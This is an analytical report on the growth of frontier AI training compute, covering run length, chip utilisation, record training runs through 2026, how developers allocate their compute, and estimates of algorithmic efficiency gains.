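If Meta had divided the 16,384 chips that trained Llama 3.1 405B between two sites, each site would have had to send the other about 1.1 trillion bits per second. The model's gradient takes up 810 billion bytes at 16 bits per number, and each site would have had to send that much at every training step. For most of the run, a step used about 16 million tokens and took about six seconds at the chips' reported speed.

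The size of the model cancels out of this calculation. A larger model has a larger gradient, but each step takes proportionally longer. With two bytes per parameter in the gradient and 6 FLOP per parameter for each token, the required speed is:

> bytes per second in each direction = achieved FLOP/s ÷ (3 × tokens per step)

For Llama 3.1, this is 6.6 × 10¹⁸ ÷ 48 million, or about 137 billion bytes per second. That rate is hard to provide over a long distance, but the total for both directions is still less than a third of what NVLink provides to a single H100. Chips that share the calculations within one layer must exchange data many times per step, so developers keep them close together and use the long-distance link only for gradients.

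Distance matters less than network capacity. Light takes about 5 milliseconds to travel 1,000 kilometres through optical fibre, which is negligible in a six-second training step. But a cluster ten times as fast would finish the same step in 0.6 seconds and need ten times the network capacity. Developers can compensate by processing more tokens per step, but beyond a certain point the extra tokens improve each adjustment very little.

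Sites can also exchange data less often. If each site trains alone for 100 steps and then shares only the accumulated change to its copy of the model, the average traffic falls to about 11 billion bits per second. But the copies diverge between exchanges, which can make the model learn less from the same amount of compute. When sites exchange gradients at every step, they all must wait for the slowest one, so a failure at one site can leave the chips at all the others idle.

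## How much do longer runs and fuller use of chips add?

Longer training runs have raised the training compute of frontier models by about 1.4x to 1.5x a year, roughly a third of its total growth. Fuller use of chips has raised it by perhaps another 1.1x a year. Neither trend can continue for long. Runs of more than about nine months are probably wasteful, because chips and algorithms improve in the meantime, and utilisation cannot exceed 100%.

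### How quickly runs have grown longer

Epoch AI has three estimates of the growth in training time, and they differ mainly in which models they cover.

| Models | Period | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Five largest language models at each date (38 models) | Since 2020 | 1.4x (90% interval 1.3x to 1.5x) |
| Ten largest models of any kind at each date | Since 2018 | 1.53x (80% interval 1.37x to 1.71x) |
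| All notable models, except fine-tuned ones | Since 2010 | 1.2x |

Epoch AI's figure for notable models is the lowest because that group includes many small models that don't need long runs. FGN, a weather model that Google DeepMind released in 2025, trained for three days, less time than AlexNet took in 2012. The 1.53x comes from Epoch AI's breakdown of compute growth, which starts two years before the language-model estimate. Even large models could train quickly then. Facebook's RoBERTa, for example, took five days in 2019. The intervals for the two frontier estimates overlap, so the difference may also be noise.

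A steady growth factor hides an uneven history. These are Epoch AI's training times for some of the largest language models:

| Model | Developer | Release | Training time (days) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | OpenAI | May 2020 | 15 |
| Megatron-Turing NLG | Microsoft and NVIDIA | October 2021 | 32 |
| PaLM | Google | April 2022 | 64 |
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | March 2023 | 95 |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | Google DeepMind | December 2023 | 100 |
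| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta | July 2024 | 89 |
| Grok 3 | xAI | February 2025 | 90 |

Training time grew 1.9x a year from GPT-3 to GPT-4, then stopped growing. If it had grown 1.4x a year after GPT-4, Grok 3 would have trained for about 180 days. Some smaller models did train that long, such as Falcon-180B from Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute. The figures are rough (other sources give 72 or 78 days for Llama 3.1 405B), but errors of that size would not hide a doubling in training time.

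### Why a later start can give a better model

A very long run can finish sooner if it starts later on a faster computer. Gottbrath, Bailin and colleagues, astronomers at the University of Arizona, worked out when this happens in *The Effects of Moore's Law and Slacking on Large Computations* (1999). They assumed that the computing power available at a given price doubles every 18 months. Waiting then saves time on any calculation that would take more than 26 months on today's machine. For a job of 41.2 months, the best plan is to wait a year, buy a new computer and finish 26 months after that, about three months ahead of someone who started at once.

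Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2022), in *The longest training run*, applied similar reasoning to AI. In their simplest model, a developer has a fixed budget and a fixed deadline. It buys all its chips on the day training starts and keeps them until the deadline. The computing power that a dollar buys grows smoothly at a rate *g*, the natural logarithm of the annual growth factor. For a run that lasts *L* years and ends at time *T*:

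> compute per dollar ∝ e^(*g* × (*T* − *L*)) × *L*

The first part is the speed of the chips available when the run starts, and the second is how long they run. Starting a little later shortens the run but makes every remaining day more productive. The two effects balance when:

> best length = 1 ÷ *g*

Better algorithms add to *g* in the same way if the developer has to choose them at the start. The model then maximises algorithm-adjusted compute. Epoch AI's updated version assumes that computing power per dollar improves 1.35x a year and algorithmic efficiency 3x:

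> *g* = ln 1.35 + ln 3 = 0.30 + 1.10 = 1.40
>
> best length = 1 ÷ 1.40 = 0.715 years, or 8.6 months

Suppose the deadline is 12 months away. The table counts one month of training with today's chips and algorithms as one unit.

| Start | Length of run | Units per month | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 12 months | 1.00 | 12.0 |
| After 3.4 months | 8.6 months | 1.49 | 12.8 |
| After 6 months | 6 months | 2.01 | 12.1 |
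| After 9 months | 3 months | 2.85 | 8.6 |

Among training runs with the same deadline, an 8.6-month run achieves the most. Extra time stops helping at about nine months, but the loss is small at first. A 12-month run achieves only 6% less than an 8.6-month run, while an 18-month run achieves 30% less. An 8.6-month run is almost three times as long as a three-month run but achieves only 1.5x as much.

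The answer also depends heavily on what improves while the developer waits. These are the results from Sevilla and colleagues, who used a slower rate of algorithmic progress (about 1.7x a year):

| What improves over time | Longest worthwhile run |
|---|---|
| Chips | 3.6 years |
| Chips and algorithms | 1.2 years |
| Chips and budgets | 9.1 months |
| Chips, algorithms and budgets | 6.5 months |
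| Chips, algorithms and budgets, with new chips added during the run | 10.2 months |

Rising budgets shorten the best run because a developer that waits to start has more money to spend. A developer that can add chips during the run doesn't have to wait for the money, so much of this effect disappears. Epoch AI therefore left budgets out of its 8.6-month estimate, which may be too long as a result. Sevilla and colleagues added the last row of the table in May 2026, and their equation for that row gives between six and seven months with the newer figures for chips and algorithms and the 2022 figure for budgets.

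### When runs might reach the limit

Epoch AI estimates that frontier language models will reach the limit on training run length in May 2027, with a 90% confidence interval from August 2025 to September 2029. The limit could be anywhere from 6.1 to 14.2 months, largely because estimates of algorithmic progress range from 2x to 6x a year.

The date is based on the fitted line for training time, which was already at about four months when Grok 3 came out. If training time instead grows 1.4x a year from Grok 3's actual 90 days, it won't reach 8.6 months until spring 2028. If training time has been flat since GPT-4, runs are not approaching the limit.

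Competition could explain why the longest training runs stopped getting longer at around three months. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) includes a scenario in which the longest runs stay at 100 days because developers are under pressure to release better models often. A longer run delays the release, and the opportunity-cost model leaves out this effect because it fixes the deadline in advance.

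Little evidence suggests that developers choose run lengths the way the model assumes. *Empirical evidence against the longest training run* tested the model on 95 past runs and found that the average run used a GPU released about two and a half years earlier, which roughly halved its computing power per dollar. If developers were trading time for better hardware, shorter runs would have used more cost-effective chips, but they did not. New chips arrive only every year or two, so delaying a three-month run by a few weeks usually gains nothing. Chips also keep their value after a run ends, which makes a short run on many chips cheaper than the model implies.

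In a comment on that post, a researcher from Epoch AI agreed that developers mostly weigh further improvement against the downside of a delayed release. He still expected training runs to stay under about a year while chips and algorithms improve at their recent pace. That is a reasonable reading, since the model explains why a developer would regret a two-year run, even though it describes poorly how developers decide.

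### What counts as one run?

Developers can also keep improving a model instead of starting again. They regularly save its parameters during training, and readers of *The longest training run* on the forum LessWrong pointed out that training can resume from a saved copy on newer chips or even with a better learning method. The *Empirical evidence* post cites a secondhand claim from members of EleutherAI, an open research group, that OpenAI changed hardware partway through training GPT-4, which made the run longer.

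The nine-month limit comes mostly from improvements in algorithms. If a developer could adopt every new algorithm during a run without losing any progress, only better chips would be worth waiting for. With chips improving 1.35x a year, the best run length would then be 40 months. Real developers are somewhere in between, because they can change the training data or add a new kind of reinforcement learning to an existing model, but often have to start over to use a new architecture.

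When a model is trained in stages, the length of its run depends partly on which stages count. If a company pre-trains a model for three months and then spends nine months on reinforcement learning, the run lasted three months if only pre-training counts and twelve if both stages do. Epoch AI's projection counts DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 as one model because the Chinese developer DeepSeek made R1 by post-training V3. Under that definition, total training compute can keep growing through additional stages even if no single stage gets longer. But developers need chips for those stages, and by a model's twelfth month of training they also need chips for its successor.

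### Growth without longer runs

If training time stops growing, more and faster chips alone would raise training compute about 2.4x a year, compared with 3.65x when runs were also getting longer. Over three years, that is about 14-fold growth instead of 49-fold.

Developers could make up the difference by buying or renting chips faster. To keep compute growing 3.65x a year, the number of chips in a frontier run would have to grow 2.6x a year instead of 1.69x. The total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown only about 2.5x a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI, so the largest runs' share of new computing power would have to rise by nearly half every year. There is room for that at first, since Grok 3 used about 100,000 H100s and companies had bought the equivalent of 20 million by the end of 2025.

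Training compute grew 4x to 5x a year between GPT-4 and Grok 3, even though Grok 3's training run was no longer than GPT-4's.

### Why chips don't reach their peak speed

Chips wait for each other as well as for their own memory. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) describes a network at Meta in which a message to another rack in the same zone takes seven times as long as one within a rack, and a message to another building takes 30 times as long.

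Mixed hardware makes the waiting worse, since a synchronised cluster runs at the pace of its slowest part. SpaceX, which now runs xAI's data centres, tried to train Grok models across Colossus 1 and two sites more than ten miles away. The links between the sites were too slow and newer chips had to wait for older ones, according to *SpaceX iznajmio Anthropicu cijeli Colossus 1*, Bug.hr's Croatian summary of Bloomberg's reporting. SpaceX instead rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic for $1.25 billion a month (Constantin, 2026, *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic*).

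xAI had around 500,000 NVIDIA GPUs. The Information, citing a person who had seen an internal memo, reported that the company's utilisation had been only about 11% in recent weeks. Bug.hr compares this with about 40% at rival developers, but the two figures may not measure the same thing. A company's chips also run experiments, which Epoch AI says get lower utilisation than final training runs because of failed jobs, debugging and gaps between runs.

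Failures take up a larger share of training time as clusters grow. They were already common in smaller clusters. Meta recorded about a hundred hardware failures in two months in its log for the 2022 model OPT-175B, according to *FailBench* (2026). A job that Salpekar and colleagues ran on about 32,000 GPUs still spent 95–97% of its time on useful training. For 100,000 GPUs, they estimate a failure every 18 minutes and a restart time of 10 minutes, which leaves 8 of every 18 minutes, or 44%, for training. If the chips reach 40% of peak speed while they work, overall utilisation falls to 18%.

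That estimate may be pessimistic. With eight GPUs per server, it implies nearly three times as many failures per server as the team measured on the smaller job. At the measured rate, a cluster of 100,000 GPUs would fail about every 50 minutes and spend 80% of its time training.

Meta's engineers also reduced the time lost to failures by dividing the cluster into groups of thousands of GPUs, each with a full copy of the model. When a chip fails, only its group restarts, while the others continue without it. On 98,000 GPUs, this cut the stall after a failure from 10 minutes to 3 and raised the share of time spent on useful training from 44% to 80%. The team found no significant loss of model quality, but it extrapolated that result from tests on 256 GPUs.

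### How much utilisation can still add

Among the 22 models for which Epoch AI had estimates, utilisation grew 1.1x a year, with a 90% confidence interval of 1.0x to 1.2x. That would account for about 7% of the growth in training compute, but the interval is also consistent with no growth in utilisation. Larger clusters and faster number formats tend to lower utilisation, and engineering improvements have to offset this.

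Fuller use of chips can add only a little to training compute. A run at 40% utilisation can gain at most a factor of 2.5 by reaching 100%, which is less than eight months of growth at the 4.17x a year that Epoch AI measured for frontier models. In practice the limit is lower, since utilisation in Epoch AI's historical data ranges from 20% to 60%. Going from 40% to 60% would raise training compute by half, about as much as longer runs used to add in a single year, and would take a little over four years if utilisation grew 1.1x a year.

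## Has the largest training run kept growing since 2024?

The largest known training run has barely grown since February 2025. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 3 took 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train and that its successor, Grok 4, took about 5 × 10²⁶. In September 2026, Epoch AI still listed Grok 4 as the largest known run. Press reports about OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra imply that it took one to four times as much compute as Grok 4, but even the top of that range is below the older trend of 4x to 5x a year.

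### The record runs

At the start of 2024, the model with the largest estimated training compute was Google's Gemini Ultra, at about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Grok 3 used nine times as much 14 months later, a growth rate of about 6x a year. Grok 4 followed in July 2025 and used only 9% more than Grok 3.

| Model | Release | Training compute (FLOP) | Source of the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Ultra | December 2023 | 5 × 10²⁵ | Epoch AI's estimate |
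| Grok 3 | February 2025 | 4.6 × 10²⁶ | Epoch AI's estimate; Musk's statement about pre-training implies 3.0 × 10²⁶ |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | roughly 2 × 10²⁶ | Inferred from OpenAI's version numbers |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5 × 10²⁶ | Epoch AI's estimate |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 0.5 to 1.8 × 10²⁷ | Calculated below from press reports |

The figure for GPT-4.5 has the weakest support. According to Transformer's 2025 article *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, each new GPT generation had used roughly 100 times as much compute as the one before. At that rate, the half generation from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5 would be a tenfold increase, to about 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. But a version number is poor evidence of training compute, and GPT-4.5 could have been larger or smaller than Grok 3.

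Grok 4 may not have set a record either. Some people suggested that training it took 10²⁷ FLOP, which Transformer calls dubious. Other estimates were closer to 10²⁶. The 9% gap between Epoch AI's figures for Grok 3 and Grok 4 is much smaller than the likely error in either figure.

If the record had kept growing from Grok 4 at the older rate, it would now be several times higher. December 2026 is about 1.4 years after Grok 4's release:

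> 5 × 10²⁶ × 4^1.4 ≈ 3.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP
>
> 5 × 10²⁶ × 5^1.4 ≈ 4.8 × 10²⁷ FLOP

If the true record is instead still 5 × 10²⁶, compute has grown only 2.3x a year since GPT-4.

### Why GPT-5 used less compute than GPT-4.5

GPT-5, which OpenAI released in the summer of 2025, broke the pattern of ever-larger GPT models. Continuing that pattern would have required about 10²⁷ FLOP of pre-training. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI used less compute than it had for GPT-4.5.

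The main reason was that improving models through reinforcement learning had come to take less additional compute than improving them through pre-training. Developers had used little compute for reinforcement learning before, so they could increase it many times over without raising the total much. If a model uses 100 units of compute for pre-training and 1 for reinforcement learning, ten times as much reinforcement learning adds 9 units, while ten times as much pre-training adds 900.

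Reinforcement learning is also a reason to use a smaller model, because a model half the size can make about twice as many attempts at its tasks with the same compute.

This advantage was temporary. In the example, two tenfold increases bring reinforcement learning to 100 units, as much as pre-training, and a third would add another 900. By late 2025, the two stages were starting to use comparable amounts of compute, and Epoch AI's researchers thought that post-training compute could not keep growing at that pace for much more than a year. They expected GPT-6 to use more pre-training compute than GPT-4.5.

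OpenAI also had commercial reasons to avoid training another very large model. Josh You of Epoch AI believes that OpenAI considered GPT-4.5 worse at coding than Claude 3.6 Sonnet, a smaller model from Anthropic. OpenAI was under pressure to release something better by summer, and it could do that sooner with reinforcement learning than by waiting for new data centres.

OpenAI also had few chips to spare. Josh You estimated that it had about 500,000 GPUs at the start of 2025 and that a run of 10²⁷ FLOP would take at least 200,000 of them, probably more. Using around half the company's chips on one run for three months, he said, "would be pretty irresponsible". A run with 100 times GPT-4's training compute would have needed about 800,000 H100s for months.

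Some observers had a simpler explanation, that larger pre-training runs no longer improved models enough to justify their cost. Grok 4 is some evidence for this, since evaluators did not find it much better than smaller models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4. But xAI may have had weaker algorithms than its competitors, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of compute.

### How developers divide their compute

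The largest training run depends on how a developer divides its chips as well as on how many it has. The same chips can serve customers, run experiments or train the next model. Epoch AI estimates how much computing power five leading developers were using in December 2025:

| Developer | H100-equivalents (median) | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000 to 2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000 to 2,549,000 |
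| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000 to 1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000 to 1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 615,000 | 551,000 to 700,000 |

The intervals for Google DeepMind and Meta are wide because their parent companies also use chips for other products and, in Google's case, rent them to customers. xAI trained the largest known model but had the least computing power of the five, so a developer's total computing power is a poor guide to the size of its largest run.

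In 2025, OpenAI split its compute about evenly between research and development and serving customers. Research and development had a larger share in 2024, and most of that share went to experiments rather than final training runs. Developers need those experiments to test whether a training method works before they commit months of chip time to it.

These shares give a rough upper limit on the compute for OpenAI's final runs in 2025. If its capacity grew at a steady percentage rate from 386,000 to 1,743,000 H100-equivalents over the year, the average was about 900,000. At 40% utilisation in 16-bit arithmetic, that is enough for 1.1 × 10²⁸ FLOP in a year. Half of this went to research and development. If final runs took less than half of the research and development compute, as in 2024, they used at most 2.8 × 10²⁷ FLOP in total. A single run of 10²⁷ FLOP would have used more than a third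 of that.

Developers could also expand by using a larger share of the world's chips. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI used only 20–30% of global AI compute in 2025, according to Epoch AI's research list, *AI scaling*. Based on the medians in the table, the three had 3.5 million H100-equivalents, or 18% of the 20.2 million that chip companies had sold by the end of 2025. Their share of installed chips was higher.

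AI developers' spending on compute is growing quickly. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Epoch AI estimates that this spending is growing 4x a year at Anthropic and 3x at OpenAI. Developers therefore have much more compute to divide than in early 2025, but they also have more customers to serve.

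### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI claims GPT-6 Astra is an ethereal 'Alien Mind' with AGI-like qualities* reports that OpenAI trained it on 100,000 NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs. 72news.ru's *OpenAI представила GPT-6 Astra и объявила эру сильного ИИ*, citing Axios, says there were more than 100,000 and that the Texas cluster was the largest OpenAI had ever used. Infobae's *OpenAI entrenó GPT-6 Astra con 100.000 GPUs* (2026) says training lasted 90 to 120 days but gives no source for this.

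Putting these figures into the compute identity gives a rough estimate. The table assumes 100,000 B200s, each with a peak of 2,200 trillion FLOP/s in 16-bit formats and twice that in FP8.

| Number format and utilisation | 90 days | 120 days |
|---|---|---|
| BF16, 30% | 5.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 6.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
| BF16, 40% | 6.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 9.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
| FP8, 30% | 1.0 × 10²⁷ FLOP | 1.4 × 10²⁷ FLOP |
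| FP8, 40% | 1.4 × 10²⁷ FLOP | 1.8 × 10²⁷ FLOP |

At the lowest value, Astra used only as much compute as Grok 4. At the highest, the record grew 3.1x a year between the two models. Growth of 4x a year would have brought the record to 2.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP by September 2026, and 5x a year to 3.2 × 10²⁷. Astra's compute could still be higher than the reports suggest if OpenAI used well over 100,000 GPUs or ran much of the reinforcement learning elsewhere.

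Infobae also estimates that the run cost between $500 million and $1 billion. It calculated this by multiplying the same number of GPUs and days by a price of $2.50 to $3.50 per GPU-hour, so the cost estimate isn't separate evidence of the run's size.

If the reports are right, almost all the growth since Grok 3 came from faster chips. xAI probably used about 100,000 H100s for some 200 million GPU-hours. OpenAI used the same number of GPUs for 216 to 288 million GPU-hours, but each was 2.2 times as fast in the same format. (Each Blackwell GPU contains two dies, so the amount of silicon did double.)

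NVIDIA's Jensen Huang expects the next model to need 400,000 GPUs. With the same type of chip and the same range of assumptions, those GPUs would perform 2 to 7 × 10²⁷ FLOP, a range that includes both trend values for December 2026. But Huang gave no start date, and he has a financial interest in the forecast because NVIDIA sells the chips.

Safety concerns also caused delays in 2026. In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* announced that the company had temporarily slowed down to strengthen its safeguards. It cited an incident involving the AI platform Hugging Face and early evidence that Astra might have dangerous hacking abilities. But short delays have little effect on the trend. When the record grows 4x a year, a month's delay lowers it at any given date by only about 11%.

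### A broken trend or a hidden one?

The record for the largest known training run can rise only when someone has enough information to estimate a larger run. If developers kept scaling at 5x a year but stopped revealing their chips, training time and model sizes, the public record would be as flat as if they had stopped scaling. The lack of a confirmed run above 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP is therefore weak evidence about whether they stopped scaling or stopped disclosing.

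Some runs are certainly hidden. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, investigated Anthropic's internal research for 11 weeks in 2026. METR found three unreleased models whose training had finished between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. The company wanted to withhold information that could help its competitors.

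METR concluded that Anthropic's models had improved about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, and was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Anthropic's training compute could still have grown at its earlier pace, but a sudden jump well above that pace is unlikely.

For other 2026 models, there are only unofficial guesses, which are too weak to establish a record. One guess is that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took about 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP to train, based on what the available hardware could train and serve. At the assumed 1.3 trillion active parameters and six FLOP per parameter per token, that would mean about 170 trillion training tokens, 11 times as many as Llama 3.1 405B had. Other people have guessed the size of Mythos models from their prices, but prices also depend on profit margins.

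The available hardware puts a looser limit on the size of hidden runs. According to Lee, Microsoft's Fairwater Atlanta site could have done about 70 training runs the size of GPT-4's in 90 to 100 days in December 2025. A single run using all of that compute would take about 1.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, three times as much as Grok 4.

Staying on the 4x trend until December 2026 would have required a training run of 3.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Completing it in 100 days would take about 1.0 million H100-equivalents in 16-bit arithmetic at 40% utilisation, or half as many in FP8. In September 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the largest data centre it listed, Amazon's New Carlisle site for Anthropic, had roughly 700,000 H100-equivalents. A developer with a site that large could have stayed on the trend only by training in FP8 and using nearly three-quarters of the site for 100 days. You (2025) did not expect another pre-training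 run of 10²⁷ FLOP until 2027.

### What OpenAI's perplexity data suggest

In November 2026, OpenAI published a different kind of evidence about pre-training. Its chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, released scores showing how well the company's models predict text after pre-training. The measure is log-perplexity, also called cross-entropy loss:

> log-perplexity = −(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ) ÷ *n*

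Here *p*₁ is the probability the model gave the correct first token, and so on for all *n* tokens in the test. Lower scores are better. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. If OpenAI used natural logarithms, as is usual, GPT-4 gave the correct token a typical probability of 40% (e^−0.91). OpenAI says its models began to produce major results in mathematics at a score of 0.76, which would correspond to a probability of 47%.

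*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) compares 13 models' log-perplexity on code from OpenAI's own codebase that the company had held out of training. The paper fits the scores with a line that can change slope once. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. Raschka (2026) sees the data as support for the view in his title, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*.

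The scores also fit the explanation for GPT-5's smaller size. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, points out that the scores changed little in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. The exception was GPT-4.5, and GPT-5.5 later scored about the same as it did. GPT-4.5's larger pre-training run had therefore made it better at prediction, even though it disappointed users. Most of the progress in OpenAI's other models came from reasoning and post-training, which this test doesn't measure.

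Pre-training scores began to improve again with GPT-5.3. A return to larger runs would explain this, but so could better algorithms or data, without any extra compute. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports that OpenAI attributes the acceleration mainly to long-term investment in research and compute, and only partly to automated research. OpenAI did not separate the effects of research and compute. The data are therefore good evidence that pre-training has kept improving, but much weaker evidence that the largest run has grown.

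The sevenfold acceleration may also be overstated. OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If the new tokens were longer on average, each would be harder to predict, and the scores would understate the progress made before 2026. Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford, has suggested that the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement, and OpenAI acknowledges that its test set is small. Pachocki described another limit, according to Mint's *Explained*. Some of the text is impossible to predict, so the score has an unknown minimum. As models approach that minimum, their scores will improve more slowly even if the models keep becoming more capable.

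Models from different companies can be compared when they are scored on the same test and the same tokens. Microsoft reported a score of 0.819 for its MAI-2 Base model under these conditions, close to that of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The two models may still have taken different amounts of compute to train.

### How many models exceed 10²⁶ FLOP?

Training compute can also spread to more models without the largest run growing. In May 2025, Epoch AI predicted that about 30 notable models would exceed 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027, with a range from about 10 in its conservative scenario to about 80 in its aggressive one.

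Epoch AI projected the compute of each year's largest run from hardware spending, computing power per dollar and training time. It then used the pattern from 2010 to 2024 to estimate how many notable models developers would release and how their compute would compare with the largest run's. The main scenario assumed that the largest run would keep growing 4.6x a year. If growth has been slower, there should also be fewer models above 10²⁶ FLOP.

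But such models have become much easier to produce. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 13,000 B200s for 100 days at 40% utilisation in BF16. Renting them at Infobae's prices would cost roughly $80 million to $110 million. All five developers in Epoch AI's table had many times that much computing power at the end of 2025.

Testing the forecast requires compute estimates for individual models, which are often missing. Of 70 notable new models in 2023, only 44 had known training compute. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 3 and Grok 4 are above the threshold, and GPT-4.5 and Astra probably are too, but four models are far fewer than the 30 in the forecast. If the forecast is right, the rest must be models whose developers have disclosed less.

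The result also depends on what counts as a separate model, since Epoch AI counts a base model and its post-trained versions as one. It searches for large models among recent releases, benchmark leaders and popular downloads, so it can't count a model that a company keeps private.

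## What changes when better algorithms are counted as compute?

Counting better algorithms as compute raises the growth of frontier training compute from about 5x a year to 15x or more. Estimates of how fast algorithms improve at the frontier range from about 3x to 10x a year, and they are far less certain than estimates of training compute. The gains from compute and algorithms also depend on each other, because some of the most valuable algorithmic improvements help much more in large training runs than in small ones.

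### Algorithm-adjusted compute

Algorithmic efficiency improves when developers need less training compute to reach the same performance. If a new method matches an old model's performance using a third of the compute, efficiency has tripled. The measure usually includes gains from better training data, because researchers have trouble separating them from gains from better algorithms.

In AXRP's podcast interview *Jaime Sevilla on Forecasting AI*, Sevilla cites AI researcher Andrej Karpathy's estimate that OpenAI's GPT-2 cost about $100,000 to train in 2019. Five years later, Karpathy trained an equivalent model for about $700, or 143 times less. If computing power per dollar improved 35% a year, as Sevilla says, cheaper hardware accounts for a factor of 4.5. The remaining factor of 32 means that algorithms and data improved about 2x a year.

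Algorithm-adjusted compute is training compute multiplied by gains in algorithmic efficiency. If training compute grows 5x a year and efficiency grows 3x, algorithm-adjusted compute grows 15x a year, or 225x over two years. A developer still using the old algorithms would then need 225 times the original compute to match the new model. If efficiency grew 6x a year instead, the two-year growth would be 900x, and at 10x a year it would be 2,500x.

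### How fast algorithms improve

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, used 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. They compared how well the models predicted text from Wikipedia and the Penn Treebank, an older collection of English text. Their method starts from a scaling law, a formula that relates a model's prediction error to its size and training data:

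> error = *A* ÷ *N*^α + *B* ÷ *D*^β

Here *N* is the number of parameters, *D* is the number of training tokens, and the other letters are constants fitted to the data. Ho and colleagues treated algorithmic progress as if it made every model and dataset larger by a fixed percentage each year. They then looked for the percentages that best explained the scores.

"Algorithmic Progress in Language Models" found that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every 8 months, a reduction of roughly 3x a year. The conference version gives a 90% interval of 2 to 22 months, or 64x to 1.5x a year.

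Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, measured performance on a wider range of tasks. They combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single capability scale, then related capability to training compute:

> capability = *k* × ln(training compute) + *b*

The value of *k* shows how much additional compute helps, and *b* shows how good the algorithms are. To estimate *k*, the researchers used three families of Meta's Llama models. Within each family, the models shared the same algorithms and data but used different amounts of compute. The average *k* was 0.168. Among the most capable models, *b* rose by 0.297 a year, so the annual efficiency gain was:

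> e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168) ≈ 6

The estimates range from 1x to 50x a year, largely because *k* is uncertain. Using only the Llama 2 family gives about 4x, and using only the Llama 3.1 family gives about 20x. If additional compute helps less, better algorithms must account for more of the progress.

The highest figures come from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies risks from advanced AI. The paper measures how quickly the compute needed to match an existing level of performance falls. For each score on Artificial Analysis's index of benchmarks, it fits a line through the models that reached that score with less compute than any before them. The median fall in required compute was 16x a year, and a weighted average was 57x.

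| Analysis | What it measures | Gain per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | Text prediction after pre-training, 2012–2023 | 3x | 1.5x to 64x |
| Ho and colleagues (2025) | Benchmarks, most capable models | 6x | 1x to 50x |
| Ho and colleagues (2025) | Benchmarks, models with the best algorithms | 9x | 3x to 40x |
| MIRI | Catching up to an earlier score, 2023–2025 | 16x to 60x | 2x to 30,000x across scores |

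Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reviews these and other estimates. Its author's best guess is 10x a year when post-training is included, with an 80% interval of 2x to 50x, but the author says this guess might change from one day to the next.

### Why the estimates disagree

Catching up is easier than advancing the frontier. Once a strong model exists, developers can train a smaller one on its outputs, a technique called distillation. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the capabilities of Google's BERT with 3% of the compute. That 3% excludes the compute used to train BERT, which DistilBERT depended on. The 16x to 60x figures therefore measure how quickly capabilities spread to developers with less compute. Multiplying them by the growth of the largest training runs would exaggerate progress at the frontier.

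The analyses also cover different years and stages of training. The data in Ho and colleagues' 2024 paper end in 2023 and leave out post-training, so they miss reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. According to Epoch AI, the first reasoning models improved results on some science and mathematics benchmarks by as much as a roughly tenfold efficiency gain would have.

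A reader of MIRI's full post on LessWrong argued that Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3 inflated the result because their developers used large amounts of compute to make up for weaker algorithms. Removing both models lowered the weighted average from 57x to 44x and left the median at 16x, and the reader withdrew the claim. Two other objections are harder to test. Developers may have tuned newer models to do well on benchmarks, and reasoning models need more compute each time someone uses them, which a comparison of training compute leaves out. The post predicts a gain of about 20x over the following year, with an 80% interval of 2x to 200x.

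The measured gain from better algorithms also depends on the performance target. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* discusses an earlier study by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, who found that the compute needed to match the image classifier AlexNet had fallen 44-fold. The gain looks small for an easier target, because old methods need little additional compute to reach it. If the target is harder, almost all the progress appears to come from algorithms, because old methods might need an enormous amount of additional compute.

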